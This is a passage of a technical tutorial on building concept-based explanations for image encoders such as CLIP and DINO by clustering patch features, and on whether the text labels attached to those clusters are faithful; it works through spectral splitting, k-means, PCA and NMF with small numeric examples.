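# Finding visual concepts by clustering image-encoder features, and testing whether their text explanations are faithful

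## What patch features, visual concepts and faithful explanations are

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into vectors, lists of numbers that other programs use to classify the image, search for it or describe it. Multimodal language models, the chatbots that accept pictures, contain a vision encoder. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built 210 such models by combining 70 encoders with three language models. They note that the encoder determines what visual information the language model gets.

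People cannot interpret the vectors directly. One line of research tries to make them readable by grouping vectors from different parts of a picture, shading the area each group covers, and attaching a short phrase to it. In a photograph of a dog, for example, the ears might be shaded and labeled "long feathered ears". Each group proposed as one unit of what the encoder represents is called a visual concept. Because the phrase is produced last, errors in earlier steps can affect it unnoticed. A group scattered in small pieces across the picture still receives a phrase, and that phrase looks no different from one attached to a clean region.

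### The vision transformer

Most current image encoders are vision transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, a network developed for text, to images with as few changes as possible. The network first cuts the image into equal squares, called patches. An image H pixels high and W pixels wide, with patches P pixels on a side, yields N = HW/P² patches, so a 224-pixel square image with 16-pixel patches yields 14 × 14 = 196. Each of these patches holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. The network puts these values in a list and multiplies it by a learned matrix to get the patch's starting vector. It then adds another learned vector that represents the patch's position in the grid.

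At the start of training, these place vectors hold no information about which patches are neighbours, and the network has to learn that from the images. The design does not force adjacent patches to end up with similar feature vectors, so patches grouped by similarity do not necessarily form a connected region.

One more vector joins the 196, and it belongs to no patch. Its job is to collect information from the whole picture, hence the name summary token. (Most papers call it the class token, even where the training uses no classes.)

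The 197 vectors then pass through a stack of layers (twelve in ViT-Base), which use attention to share information between them. Each layer multiplies every vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. For each vector, it compares the query with all 197 keys, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted average of the values to that vector. It does this several times in parallel with different matrices, and a small network then processes each vector separately. Attention isn't limited to neighbouring patches, so even in the first layer, a patch on a dog's ear can use information from a patch in the far corner of the picture.

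The encoder outputs the summary token and one vector per patch, called the patch feature. Each patch feature has a place in the grid, but after twelve rounds of exchange it no longer describes only the 256 pixels there, and two patches may have similar features because of what surrounds them. The grid also limits the detail of any explanation built on it, since an ear may fill only ten of the 196 squares. Patches of 8 pixels give 784 features instead, but they take longer to process. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) reported that their small encoder processed 1,007 images a second with the larger patches and 180 with the smaller ones.

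### CLIP and DINO

The architecture leaves open what the features come to represent. Training settles that, and the main schemes differ in whether language plays a part.

Both compare vectors, and features are usually compared by cosine similarity, cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖). This measure does not depend on the vectors' lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

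Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP's image encoder and text encoder together on 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 pairs, raises the cosine similarity between each image and its own text, and lowers it for the roughly one billion wrong pairings within the batch. CLIP can then classify photographs without further training. A user encodes a sentence for each class name, such as "an image of a beagle", and picks the class whose encoding is closest to the image's.

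The caption is compared only with one vector for the whole image, and no patch has a caption of its own. *CLIP Tricks You* (2026), a study of how to discard unneeded patches, found that the patches on the object a text names tend to have low similarity to that text. For example, patches on a dog tend to have low similarity to the word "dog". This held in CLIP and two of its relatives, and in one encoder with 729 patches per image, the ranks of these patches clustered near the very bottom. Raw patch-to-phrase similarity is therefore a poor guide to what a patch depicts. *TIPSv2* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that recent encoders with text training still match single patches with words poorly.

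DINO learns from images alone. Caron and colleagues trained two copies of one network, a student and a teacher. The student processes several crops of a picture, some of them small, and learns to match the teacher's output, which comes only from large crops. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. The student may therefore see little more than a dog's ear and have to produce an output that fits most of the dog. When Caron and colleagues plotted the attention of the summary token in the last layer, it traced the outlines of objects, although the network had been trained without outlines or labels. According to *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026), DINOv2 adds a loss that trains the student's features at patches hidden from it to match the teacher's features at the same places. This loss trains patch features directly, which makes them attractive for grouping. But DINO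 has no text encoder, so a phrase for a DINO group has to come from another model and is subject to that model's errors.

Newer versions of these encoders are now in use. DINOv3, released in August 2025, has up to 7 billion parameters and, according to Meta's *Introducing DINOv3*, was trained on 1.7 billion images. Larger models are not always better for grouping, though. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports that patch features deteriorate during long training runs in models above about 300 million parameters, and adds a training phase to repair them. Among caption-trained models, Meta's MetaCLIP 2 and Perception Encoder continue the CLIP line. Google's SigLIP classifies each image-caption pair separately as a match or not, whereas CLIP compares pairs across the batch. The current version, described in *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025), adds DINO-style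 losses for the last fifth of training, so the DINO and CLIP families now partly overlap. *Clipstral* (2026) introduces an encoder from the company Mistral and compares it with MetaCLIP 2, Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2.

### From heatmaps to concepts

Long before anyone grouped patch features, researchers explained image classifiers with heatmaps, which colour each pixel by how much it mattered to the output. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) shows two heatmaps of the same photograph of a dog, one giving the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". They look essentially the same. Similar heatmaps can accompany a correct answer or an absurd one because they show which parts of the image mattered but not how the network interpreted them. Rudin adds that papers usually print only the heatmap for the correct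 class, which hides the problem.

The gap is worse for fine distinctions. Sammani and Deligiannis (2024) point out in *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* that a heatmap for a dog breed tends to highlight the entire dog. The reader cannot tell from this whether the snout, the ears or the coat distinguished the breed.

A concept-based explanation consists of a set of visual concepts, a measure of how strongly each is present in the image, and a weight for how much each contributes to the output. Researchers find the concepts by clustering features, for instance with k-means, or by training sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a feature as a sum of a few learned components. Such an explanation can separate the ear from the snout, where a heatmap may show a single blob. It also lets a reader look up other images containing the same concept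 and see what they share. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) argue in *CFM* that named concepts can help a user judge whether a model was right for the right reasons. They also observe that existing methods often fail to anchor the concepts in the correct part of the image.

### Three claims in one phrase

Suppose a cocker spaniel sits on a lawn. CLIP, given a list of breeds, picks "cocker spaniel". The explanation shades a dozen patches over the dog's ears and prints "long feathered ears" beside them. A reader will take this in as one statement. It contains three, and they can fail separately:

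- The unit claim: the shaded region corresponds to a unit in the encoder's features.
- The description claim: the phrase describes the region.
- The effect claim: the concept affected the output.

The unit claim can be false even when the phrase fits the patches and the patches affect CLIP's answer. Suppose a person draws a loop around the ears in a photograph. The phrase describes what is inside the loop, and painting over the ears might well make CLIP answer wrongly, but the loop is no evidence of how the encoder organises its features. A clustering algorithm can also draw a boundary that doesn't reflect that organisation. K-means returns as many groups as the user requests, whether or not the features fall into groups. The features of the ear patches may blend into those of the neck and back without any gap, and the boundary may fall at the edge of the ear only because of where the algorithm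 started. A second run from a different starting point would then put it elsewhere. Painting over the ears would still change CLIP's answer for this photograph, but there would be no concept that lets us expect the same effect in another.

The description claim can fail while the other two hold. Suppose the shading covers the spaniel's muzzle. The muzzle patches form a tight group that recurs on other dogs, and hiding them lowers the score for "cocker spaniel", but the phrase is "long feathered ears", which describes the dog but not the shaded region. Sammani and Deligiannis name a region by drawing a red circle around it or blurring its surroundings, encoding the altered picture with CLIP and finding the nearest phrases in a fixed list of 4,229. The circle leaves the rest of the dog visible, including its ears, so this mistake is plausible. They report that many different regions received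 the same phrase until they added a step to spread the phrases out.

A phrase can also fail in a subtler way, by being correct only for this photograph. Suppose the group covers the spaniel's ears here, but a retriever's tail and a shaggy rug in other images. The encoder's concept is then something like long wavy hair, and the reader called it "ears" because they had seen only this photograph.

To illustrate the effect claim, suppose the ears are a genuine unit, the phrase fits them, and the list holds only "cocker spaniel" and "springer spaniel", both breeds with feathered ears. Suppose also that the photograph has a cosine similarity of 0.31 to the cocker sentence and 0.27 to the springer sentence, and that painting over the ears lowers these scores to 0.29 and 0.25. CLIP's probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, which is still 0.04, so it gives the same answer with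 the same confidence. A deletion test, which removes a part and measures the change in output, would therefore find an effect if the tester recorded the raw score, but none if the tester recorded the choice of breed.

In some encoders, the patch features that leave the last layer cannot affect the output at all. The original vision transformer classifies an image using only the final state of the summary token, and *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) explains that CLIP's vision transformer adopts that design. Overwriting all 196 of the final patch features with zeros would not change the classification. A group of them may reflect something that influenced the summary token in earlier layers, but the group itself cannot have influenced the answer. SigLIP, however, pools the patch features after the last layer, and Clipstral takes the largest value at each position across its merged patch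 vectors. The same shaded ears could therefore affect the output in one encoder but not in another.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that people often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. They wrote about language models, but *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) applies the distinction to models that handle images and text. It also repeats a warning from earlier work that a faithful explanation is not the same as a sound argument about the task. For example, if a model recognises spaniels by the lawn, the faithful explanation is "lawn", even though "long feathered ears" would be a better argument for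 the label.

A concept-based explanation can mislead even a careful reader, who may take an accurate description as evidence for the unit claim and the effect claim. Spaniels do have long feathered ears, and anyone can compare that phrase with the shading and agree. Human inspection is therefore a reasonable test of the description claim, at least for the picture at hand. It can't test the other two claims, which concern vectors and computations that no one can see in the photograph. Jacovi and Goldberg would keep human judgement of an explanation's quality out of any test of faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

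They also argue that a useful explanation isn't necessarily faithful. In their hypothetical example, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the better-looking explanations and perform better, even though the highlighting is unrelated to how the model decided.

In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja define faithfulness using a surrogate, a rule that computes an output from the explanation alone. The closer this output is to the model's real output, the more faithful the explanation. Using a simple surrogate, they found that many visually compelling concept methods are not faithful. Rudin objects to output-matching in general because two rules can agree on nearly every case while using different information. For example, where race is correlated with age and criminal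 history, a rule based on race can imitate fairly well a model that predicts rearrest from those two factors, but it would be a false account of the model. This objection applies less to Kumar and Ahuja's measure than to most, because their surrogate starts from the encoder's own features rather than from outside facts about the image. Even so, a poor match is stronger evidence that an explanation is unfaithful than a good match is that it is faithful.

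Nobody in this debate expects an explanation to be perfectly faithful, because explanations simplify. Rudin points out that a completely faithful explanation would be the model itself. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness comes in degrees and may vary by model, task or kind of input. For example, the shaded ears might be a fair account of how CLIP tells spaniels from beagles but a poor one of how it tells two spaniels apart.

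## From an image to clusters of patches, step by step

Sammani and Deligiannis use CLIP's image encoder to cluster patches in four steps before attaching any phrases. They choose a feature for every patch, compare all the patches of an image with one another, keep the patches that seem to lie on the main object, and group these across many images of the same class. The steps use no text, training or gradients, and they don't record how close each decision was.

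### Tokens and keys

In the first step, for example, ViT-B/16, the base-size CLIP encoder with 16-pixel patches, turns a 224-pixel photograph of the cocker spaniel into a matrix f with N = 196 rows, one per patch, and C = 768 columns. The matrix excludes the summary token.

The rows can hold different kinds of vectors, because every layer computes several for each patch. One is the layer's output, which this literature calls the token. The others are the query, key and value that the layer uses in attention. Sammani and Deligiannis tried the tokens and the keys of the last layer. The layer computes the key before it mixes information between patches, and the token afterwards.

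In CLIP, the difference matters for the effect claim. The last layer's patch tokens can't influence the answer, but its keys can, because they help determine how much weight each patch gets in the summary token. The content a patch adds comes from its value, so a cluster of keys groups patches by how they attract attention rather than by what they contribute.

Most of the evidence on this choice comes from DINO, and it favours keys. *Deep ViT Features as Dense Visual Descriptors* (2021) grouped patches to find the kind of object shared by a set of images, and measured how much the area found overlapped the true one. Keys reached 79.5%, queries 72.7%, tokens 69.2% and values 49.2%. *Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels* (2021), which introduced a method for drawing a box around an object, reports a loss of at least 11 percentage points when queries or values replace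 keys. In *Deep Spectral Methods*, Melas-Kyriazi, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022) also chose keys, and suggest that they work well because attention uses them to bring similar patches together.

The advantage shrinks for finer distinctions. *Deep ViT Features as Dense Visual Descriptors* also tested how well the features match annotated points on objects between pairs of pictures. With last-layer features, keys matched 47.1% of the points correctly and tokens 46.1%. Features from two layers earlier did better, at 52.3% for keys and 50.1% for tokens. The setting that best separates a dog from a lawn may therefore not be the best one for separating the dog's ears from its muzzle, which is the task that matters for visual concepts.

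### Splitting the patches in two

The second step compares every patch with every other by computing A = ffᵀ, a 196 × 196 table called the affinity matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the dot product of the features of patches i and j. You can view the matrix as a network in which each patch is a node and each entry is the strength of the link between two patches.

The next step is easier to follow with a picture of only six patches and features of two numbers each. Three patches lie on the dog, with features (1.0, 0.1), (0.9, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.0). The other three lie on the lawn, with features (0.1, 1.0), (0.2, 0.9) and (0.0, 0.8). The affinity between the first two dog patches is 0.92, and the affinity between the first dog patch and the first lawn patch is 0.20.

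An eigenvector of A is a list e of numbers, one per patch. Multiplying e by A only scales it, so Ae = λe for some number λ. In this example, the eigenvector with the largest λ is proportional to (1.1, 1.1, 0.8, 1.1, 1.1, 0.8). Its entries all have the same sign, so they cannot divide the patches. The eigenvector with the second-largest λ is proportional to (0.9, 0.7, 0.8, −0.9, −0.7, −0.8), and its signs separate the dog from the lawn. Sammani and Deligiannis keep the patches with a positive entry in this second eigenvector and call them prominent.

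They also call it the Fiedler eigenvector, and here the terminology is loose. Fiedler's result concerns a different matrix, the graph Laplacian L = D − A, where D is a diagonal matrix holding each patch's total affinity. For any list x of one number per patch,

xᵀLx = Σ Aᵢⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all pairs of patches. When the affinities are not negative, this quantity is small if similar patches have similar numbers. It is zero if all patches have the same number, which is the Laplacian's first eigenvector and of no use for a split. The Fiedler vector is the one with the next smallest eigenvalue. Because it is perpendicular to the constant list, it must have entries of both signs, and the change of sign tends to fall where the links are weak. According to *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007), both ideas date from 1973, when Donath and Hoffman proposed dividing a network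 by the eigenvectors of its table of links and Fiedler connected the division to the Laplacian. The procedure that Sammani and Deligiannis write down follows Donath and Hoffman.

The choice between A and L can matter when patches differ widely in total affinity. If every patch had the same total d, then L would equal dI − A, where I is the identity matrix, and the two matrices would share their eigenvectors in reverse order. In the six-patch example the totals are 3.3 and 2.4, close enough for both methods to give the same split. Totals can differ far more among real patches. Tripling the length of a patch's vector triples its affinity with every other patch, and can pull the eigenvectors of A towards that patch. The normalised Laplacian, D^(−1/2)(D − A)D^(−1/2), corrects for differences in total affinity. Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues use this version, set negative affinities to zero and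 add a term for similarity of colour. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Transformers for Unsupervised Object Discovery using Normalized Cut*, discard the strengths of the affinities and instead give two patches a link of 1 if their cosine similarity is at least 0.2, and 0.00001 otherwise.

### Choosing the foreground side

If Ae = λe, then −e satisfies the same equation, and a numerical routine may return either vector. The signs therefore separate the patches into two groups but do not indicate which group is the object, so a further rule is needed to choose one. Sammani and Deligiannis keep the positive group without stating how they orient the vector.

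Earlier methods do state a rule. Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues keep the smaller of the two regions, since an object usually takes up less of the picture than its surroundings. This rule would fail on a close-up in which the spaniel fills most of the frame. Wang and colleagues cut at the average of the entries and keep the side that contains the entry furthest from zero. They reason that object patches have larger entries because their links to the picture as a whole are weaker. Both rules result in a tie on the six patches above, because each side has three patches and the extreme entries are 0.9 and −0.9. Exact ties will be rare in real images, but near-ties can occur.

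The pipeline continues even after a wrong choice here. If this step keeps the lawn and discards the dog, the next step divides the lawn into clusters, and a later step assigns a phrase to each cluster.

Indirect evidence suggests that Sammani and Deligiannis usually choose the sign that gives the main object's patches positive entries. They blurred the patches with negative entries and had CLIP classify the ImageNet validation images again. Accuracy fell from 67.7% to 64.4% for ViT-B/16 and from 74.8% to 72.8% for the larger ViT-L/14. If the sign were random, the main object would have been blurred in half of the images, and accuracy would probably have fallen further. It is hard to say how much further, because they don't report accuracy with the positive patches blurred instead. A moderate blur may also have little effect on CLIP's accuracy, whichever patches are blurred.

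### What locating objects reveals about the features

Sammani and Deligiannis compared features by drawing a box around the most prominent region of each ImageNet validation image. They tested two ways of finding that region, the eigenvector of the affinity matrix ("graph decomposition") and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the features vary most. They scored the boxes with CorLoc, the standard measure for this task. Siméoni, Zablocki and colleagues (2023) define CorLoc in *Unsupervised Object Localization in the Era of Self-Supervised ViTs* as the percentage of correct boxes, where a box is correct if its overlap with a true object box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover, exceeds 0.5.

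| Features | Decomposition | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys | Graph | 54.0% | 46.9% |
| Keys | PCA | 46.9% | 39.3% |
| Tokens | Graph | 55.8% | 30.7% |
| Tokens | PCA | 1.0% | 30.0% |

With graph decomposition, tokens score 1.8 points higher than keys in the smaller encoder, ViT-B/16, but 16.2 points lower in the larger one. Testing only ViT-B/16 would therefore have led to a poor choice for the larger encoder. Keys are the safer default, and it seems wise to repeat the comparison for each new encoder. Sammani and Deligiannis connect the result to how the features change through the network. The keys stay similar from layer to layer, while the last layer's tokens differ from those of all earlier layers, which they attribute to the need to align with language. But they measured this in ViT-B/16, where tokens did well, so it can't be the whole explanation.

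The 1.0% is harder to interpret. Sammani and Deligiannis take PCA's poor results as a sign that the features contain complex relationships that linear combinations cannot capture, so that a graph is necessary. The algebra does not support this. If Ae = λe and A = ffᵀ, then e = fw, where w = fᵀe/λ. Each patch's entry in the eigenvector is therefore the dot product of its feature with one fixed vector w, and that is a linear combination. PCA computes an entry of the same kind. The main difference is that PCA normally subtracts the average feature first. On the six patches, PCA's first component gives exactly the same split as the second eigenvector of A. (Setting negative affinities to zero, as Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues do, would break the equivalence, but the formula Sammani and Deligiannis give has no such cut-off.)

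A more mundane fault probably explains the 1.0%. A score near zero would fit a component that responds to a few stray patches and gives a tiny box. Random signs would still get about half of the images right. Always keeping the background would also score higher, because a box around the background spans nearly the whole picture and counts as correct whenever the object fills more than half of it. The problem does not carry over to the larger encoder, where PCA and graph decomposition practically tie on tokens. The 1.0% is a reason to check PCA's output for this encoder and feature, but it is weak evidence that graph decomposition is better in general.

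All four rows of the table concern finding a whole object. ImageNet has boxes for whole dogs but not for parts such as ears, so the table does not show which features best divide a dog into parts.

### K-means on the kept patches

The steps so far treat each image separately. Sammani and Deligiannis next pool the prominent patches from B images of one class and divide them into L groups, using k-means or PCA. In their ImageNet experiments, B is 50, the number of validation images per class, and L is 5.

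K-means describes each cluster by its centroid, the average of its members. For a chosen number of clusters K, it looks for centroids μ₁, …, μ_K that make the total squared distance from each patch to its nearest centroid as small as possible:

J = Σᵢ minₖ ‖fᵢ − μₖ‖².

The usual algorithm starts from K centroids, such as K randomly chosen patches. It assigns every patch to the nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the average of its assigned patches, and repeats these two steps until no patch changes cluster. Neither step can increase J, so the algorithm eventually stops, though not always at the best solution. Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024) use k-means to inspect several kinds of encoder in *Neuro-Activated Vision Explanations*. They name dependence on the starting centroids as the method's main limitation, although they noticed no significant variation between their own runs.

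The six vectors from before can serve again. Let them now stand for patches that survived the split, the first three on the spaniel's ears and the last three on its muzzle. Start with the centroids at (1.0, 0.1) and (0.1, 1.0). Each patch joins the centroid on its own side, and the averages are

- ears: ((1.0 + 0.9 + 0.8)/3, (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.0)/3) = (0.9, 0.1)
- muzzle: ((0.1 + 0.2 + 0.0)/3, (1.0 + 0.9 + 0.8)/3) = (0.1, 0.9)

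In the next round no patch changes sides, so the algorithm stops, with J = 0.08.

We now add a patch on the cheek with the feature (0.6, 0.5). Its squared distance is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25 to the ear centroid and 0.5² + 0.4² = 0.41 to the muzzle centroid. It resembles neither group much, but k-means must assign every patch to a cluster, so it puts this one with the ears. The ear centroid then moves to (0.825, 0.2), and the squared distance from the cheek patch falls to about 0.14. Measuring the fit only at the end would therefore understate how far the patch was from the centroid when it was assigned. The patch still accounts for just over half of J, but readers can't see this from the concept map, which shows the cheek in the same colour as the ears.

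J does not depend on where a patch lies in the picture. Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, call the pooled matrix a "bag of features" because its rows can be shuffled without changing the result. They are describing a different factorisation, but the same is true of k-means. With the same features, the cheek patch would have joined the ear cluster even if it had come from the dog's tail or from another photograph.

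The length of the vectors also affects the clusters, since squared distance depends on it. Boubekki and colleagues first scale each layer's features to length 1. The squared distance between two such vectors a and b is 2 − 2 cos(a, b), so k-means groups them by direction. They also combine features from several layers when they want finer detail, whereas Sammani and Deligiannis use only the last layer.

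### PCA on the same patches

PCA produces directions instead of the groups that k-means produces, and each patch has a positive or negative score on every direction. The scores vary most along the first direction. Each later direction captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while staying perpendicular to the earlier ones.

For the three ear patches and three muzzle patches, the average feature is (0.5, 0.5). The first component points along (1, −1) and accounts for 97% of the variation. The ear patches have positive scores on it and the muzzle patches have negative ones, so this component alone captures the whole contrast between them.

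A concept map needs regions, however, so the scores have to be turned into assignments. When Boubekki and colleagues drew PCA maps for comparison, they assigned each location to the component with the largest absolute score. That rule assigns all six patches to the first component and merges the ears and muzzle into one concept, although k-means with two clusters separates them perfectly. Collins and colleagues raise a related objection. PCA rebuilds a feature by adding and subtracting components, and since positive and negative parts cancel, a component is hard to interpret by itself.

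When Boubekki and colleagues increased the number of units, k-means kept dividing the scene into finer parts, while the PCA map hardly changed beyond six components. They judged this by eye on a few example images, but the PCA result is consistent with the math, since later components hold less variation and so rarely have the largest score.

In *Clustering for Explainability*, Lambert, Soni and colleagues cluster activation maps instead of patches. They use a ResNet-50, an older convolutional network whose last layer produces 2,048 small activation maps per image. In terms of the matrix f, they cluster the columns, whereas Sammani and Deligiannis cluster the rows. The heatmaps produced by clustering columns can overlap, so the same spot on the ear may belong to several concepts, whereas clustering rows assigns each patch to exactly one.

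### One image, one class or a whole dataset

Running k-means on the patches of a single photograph would produce clusters that fit that photograph closely, but the cluster numbers would not correspond between photographs. Cluster 2 might be the ears in one picture and the collar in the next, so one would have to match clusters across photographs to claim that the encoder has a unit for ears.

Pooling the images avoids this, because all of them share the same centroids. It can also show that a concept is broader than it looks. Boubekki and colleagues ran their method on 800 photographs of birds, with ten clusters for the whole class. One cluster covered heads, eyes, tails and long feathers, as well as watermarks.

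Sammani and Deligiannis's choice to pool 50 images is a compromise. A reader can look up the same cluster in 49 other pictures, and the images are similar enough for five clusters to describe them reasonably well. But each set of clusters covers only one class, so the ears of cocker spaniels and springer spaniels get separate centroids, and the procedure doesn't establish whether the two are the same concept. The number of clusters is also the same for every picture. Patches from a portrait of only a dog's head are still assigned to the same five clusters, which also have to cover bodies and tails.

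K-means can handle a large number of patches. Fifty images give at most 50 × 196 = 9,800 patches, so comparing each patch with five centroids takes at most 49,000 distance calculations per round. An affinity matrix grows much faster because it compares every patch with every other. For all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, it would have about 96 trillion entries. Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues would ideally have built one Laplacian for an entire dataset, but this was computationally infeasible. Instead, they divided each image into 15 segments using the eigenvectors of its own Laplacian, cropped the image around each segment, encoded the crops, and ran k-means on the resulting vectors from all images.

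They compared their staged method with two simpler procedures on PASCAL VOC 2012, a dataset with 20 object classes and a background class. The score is the mean overlap between predicted and true regions. K-means on all patches of all images at once, with 21 clusters, scored 5.3%. Running k-means within each image, averaging the features in each segment, and clustering the averages scored 12.1%. The staged method scored 30.8%.

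The first gain, from 5.3% to 12.1%, comes from grouping patches within each image beforehand, which is evidence against clustering them directly across a dataset. The experiment does not separate the effects of the three changes behind the second gain: using eigenvectors instead of k-means within the image, adding colour to the affinities, and encoding each crop afresh instead of averaging its patch features.

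The score also rewards clusters that match object classes, but a visual concept need not match a class. *Deep ViT Features as Dense Visual Descriptors* plotted DINO's patch features for five kinds of animal and found that they grouped mainly by body part, even across species, while features from a transformer trained on class labels grouped by species. A cluster containing the ears of dogs, cats and horses would score badly on PASCAL VOC, yet it is the kind of unit that concept-based explanations are meant to use. The 5.3% shows that dataset-wide clusters of patches are poor object detectors, but it doesn't measure whether they are poor concepts.

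### Where the method comes from

Most parts of this pipeline are older than its use on CLIP. In 2018, Collins and colleagues stacked the features of several images from convolutional networks into one matrix. They approximated it by the product of two smaller non-negative matrices and treated each factor as the centroid of a cluster. In a set of photographs of a gymnast, a single factor covered most of her body. Using two factors separated her midsection from her limbs, using three separated her arms from her legs, and adding a fourth picked out the beam. They warned that a single factor may cover the background instead of the object, which is another form of the foreground problem.

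The first attempts to find objects with vision transformers used the attention maps of DINO's summary token. Siméoni and colleagues explain that this was not enough because the parallel attention computations within a layer highlight different objects and regions, and the maps become noisier in complex scenes. Researchers therefore turned to the patch features, especially the keys.

*Deep ViT Features as Dense Visual Descriptors* is the closest precedent for the concept step. It applied k-means to the patches of all images together, then used the summary token's attention to choose the foreground clusters. A cluster got a vote from each image where its patches received enough attention on average, and the method kept clusters with votes from enough images. A second round of k-means divided the remaining patches into parts. On 1,500 pictures of animal faces, ten clusters covered ears, foreheads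 and whiskers consistently across species.

Sammani and Deligiannis reverse the order of the first two operations. They remove the background within each image, using the spectral method of Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues, and then pool the patches. This loses a safeguard of the older order, in which a background cluster survived the vote only if it attracted attention in many images. With the new order, if foreground and background are swapped in one image's eigenvector, that image's background patches, such as those showing a lawn, enter the pool.

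Nearly all of this earlier evidence comes from DINO and may not hold for other encoders. Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues tested their box-drawing method on two small transformers with the same architecture but different training. The method located an object in 61.6% of the PASCAL VOC 2007 images with DINO's training, but in 37.3% with that of MoCo-v3, which also uses no labels. CLIP's training differs from DINO's even more, because CLIP learns to match whole images to captions. Sammani and Deligiannis also observe that noisy, scattered clusters are less of a problem in DINO.

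## Choosing a method of decomposition and the number of concepts

K-means put the cheek patch with the ears because it has to assign every patch to exactly one cluster. Other methods would let the patch belong partly to the ears and partly to the muzzle, or leave it out. The methods make different assumptions about what a concept is, so they can extract different concepts from the same features.

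### One equation with different constraints

In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) showed that many of these methods are versions of a single problem, known as dictionary learning. Stack the patch features into a matrix H, with one row per patch, and look for two matrices Z and D such that

H ≈ ZD.

Each row of the dictionary D is a vector that represents one concept. Each row of Z holds one patch's coefficients for all the concepts. Multiplying each concept's vector by its coefficient and adding up the results gives an approximation of the patch's feature. All the methods fit Z and D by reducing the squared error ‖H − ZD‖², but they allow different values in Z and D.

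K-means puts the strictest constraint on Z. In each row, one coefficient is 1 and the others are 0, so the rebuilt feature is a centroid and the squared error is the quantity J from the previous section. In that section's example, the centroids were (0.9, 0.1) for the ears and (0.1, 0.9) for the muzzle, and the cheek patch had the feature (0.6, 0.5). Rebuilding the cheek from the ear centroid alone leaves a squared error of 0.25. If both coefficients can take any non-negative value, 0.61 of the ear vector plus 0.49 of the muzzle vector gives (0.6, 0.5) almost exactly, and a concept map can show the cheek as partly ear and partly muzzle. But loosening a constraint can never make the best fit worse, so the smaller error is not evidence that the encoder represents a cheek as a mixture.

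### ACE: clusters of image segments

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani et al., 2019) introduces ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), which clusters pieces of images instead of patch features. It takes about 50 images of one class and divides each into segments of similar colour three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It stretches each piece to the network's input size, runs the network on it, and clusters the resulting vectors with k-means. It then discards pieces far from their centroid, which should remove, for example, a patch of grass that appears in only one photograph of a police van.

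Finally, ACE gives each cluster a TCAV score. This is the fraction of the class's images for which the network's output for that class would rise if the image's features moved slightly towards the concept.

ACE's examples look tidy because a segment is normally one connected region. But pixel colours, not the encoder, determine its boundary. The network also processes each segment alone and enlarged, whereas in the original photograph an ear patch exchanges information with the rest of the picture. An ACE cluster shows that the network represents certain cut-out segments similarly, which supports the unit claim less strongly than a cluster of features from whole photographs would.

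### ICE and CRAFT: parts that add up

ICE and CRAFT use non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), in which neither Z nor D can contain negative numbers. A patch can contain several concepts, and because concepts can only be added, they tend to behave like parts of a whole. According to Fel and colleagues, ICE factorizes the features before averaging them over the image, so each location has its own coefficients. CRAFT factorizes averaged features, so its coefficients don't indicate location. For a new image, *CRAFT* (2022) keeps D fixed and finds the non-negative coefficients with the smallest squared error.

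(Surveys disagree about where ICE belongs. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, list it among methods with perpendicular concepts, as in PCA. Fel and colleagues list it under NMF, but mention that its inventors also proposed a close relative of PCA.)

These methods suit convolutional networks, whose layers typically end with ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The patch features of a vision transformer, however, contain both positive and negative numbers. If Z and D have no negative entries, their product has none either, so the closest NMF can get to a patch feature of (0.6, −0.5) is (0.6, 0), however many concepts it uses.

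The obvious ways to remove negative numbers distort the features. Setting them to zero makes (0.6, −0.5) and (0.6, −0.1) identical. Adding a constant to every number preserves distances, so it wouldn't affect k-means, but it changes directions. For example, the features (0.6, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.6) have a cosine similarity of −0.98, and adding 1 to every entry raises it to 0.57. NMF would then be likely to build two nearly opposite features from a shared concept.

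A better solution is semi-NMF, which allows negative numbers in D but not in Z. Concepts can still be added but not subtracted. However, a negative entry in one concept's vector can cancel a positive entry in another's, so the concepts are less strictly parts of a whole than they are in NMF.

### MCD: concepts as subspaces

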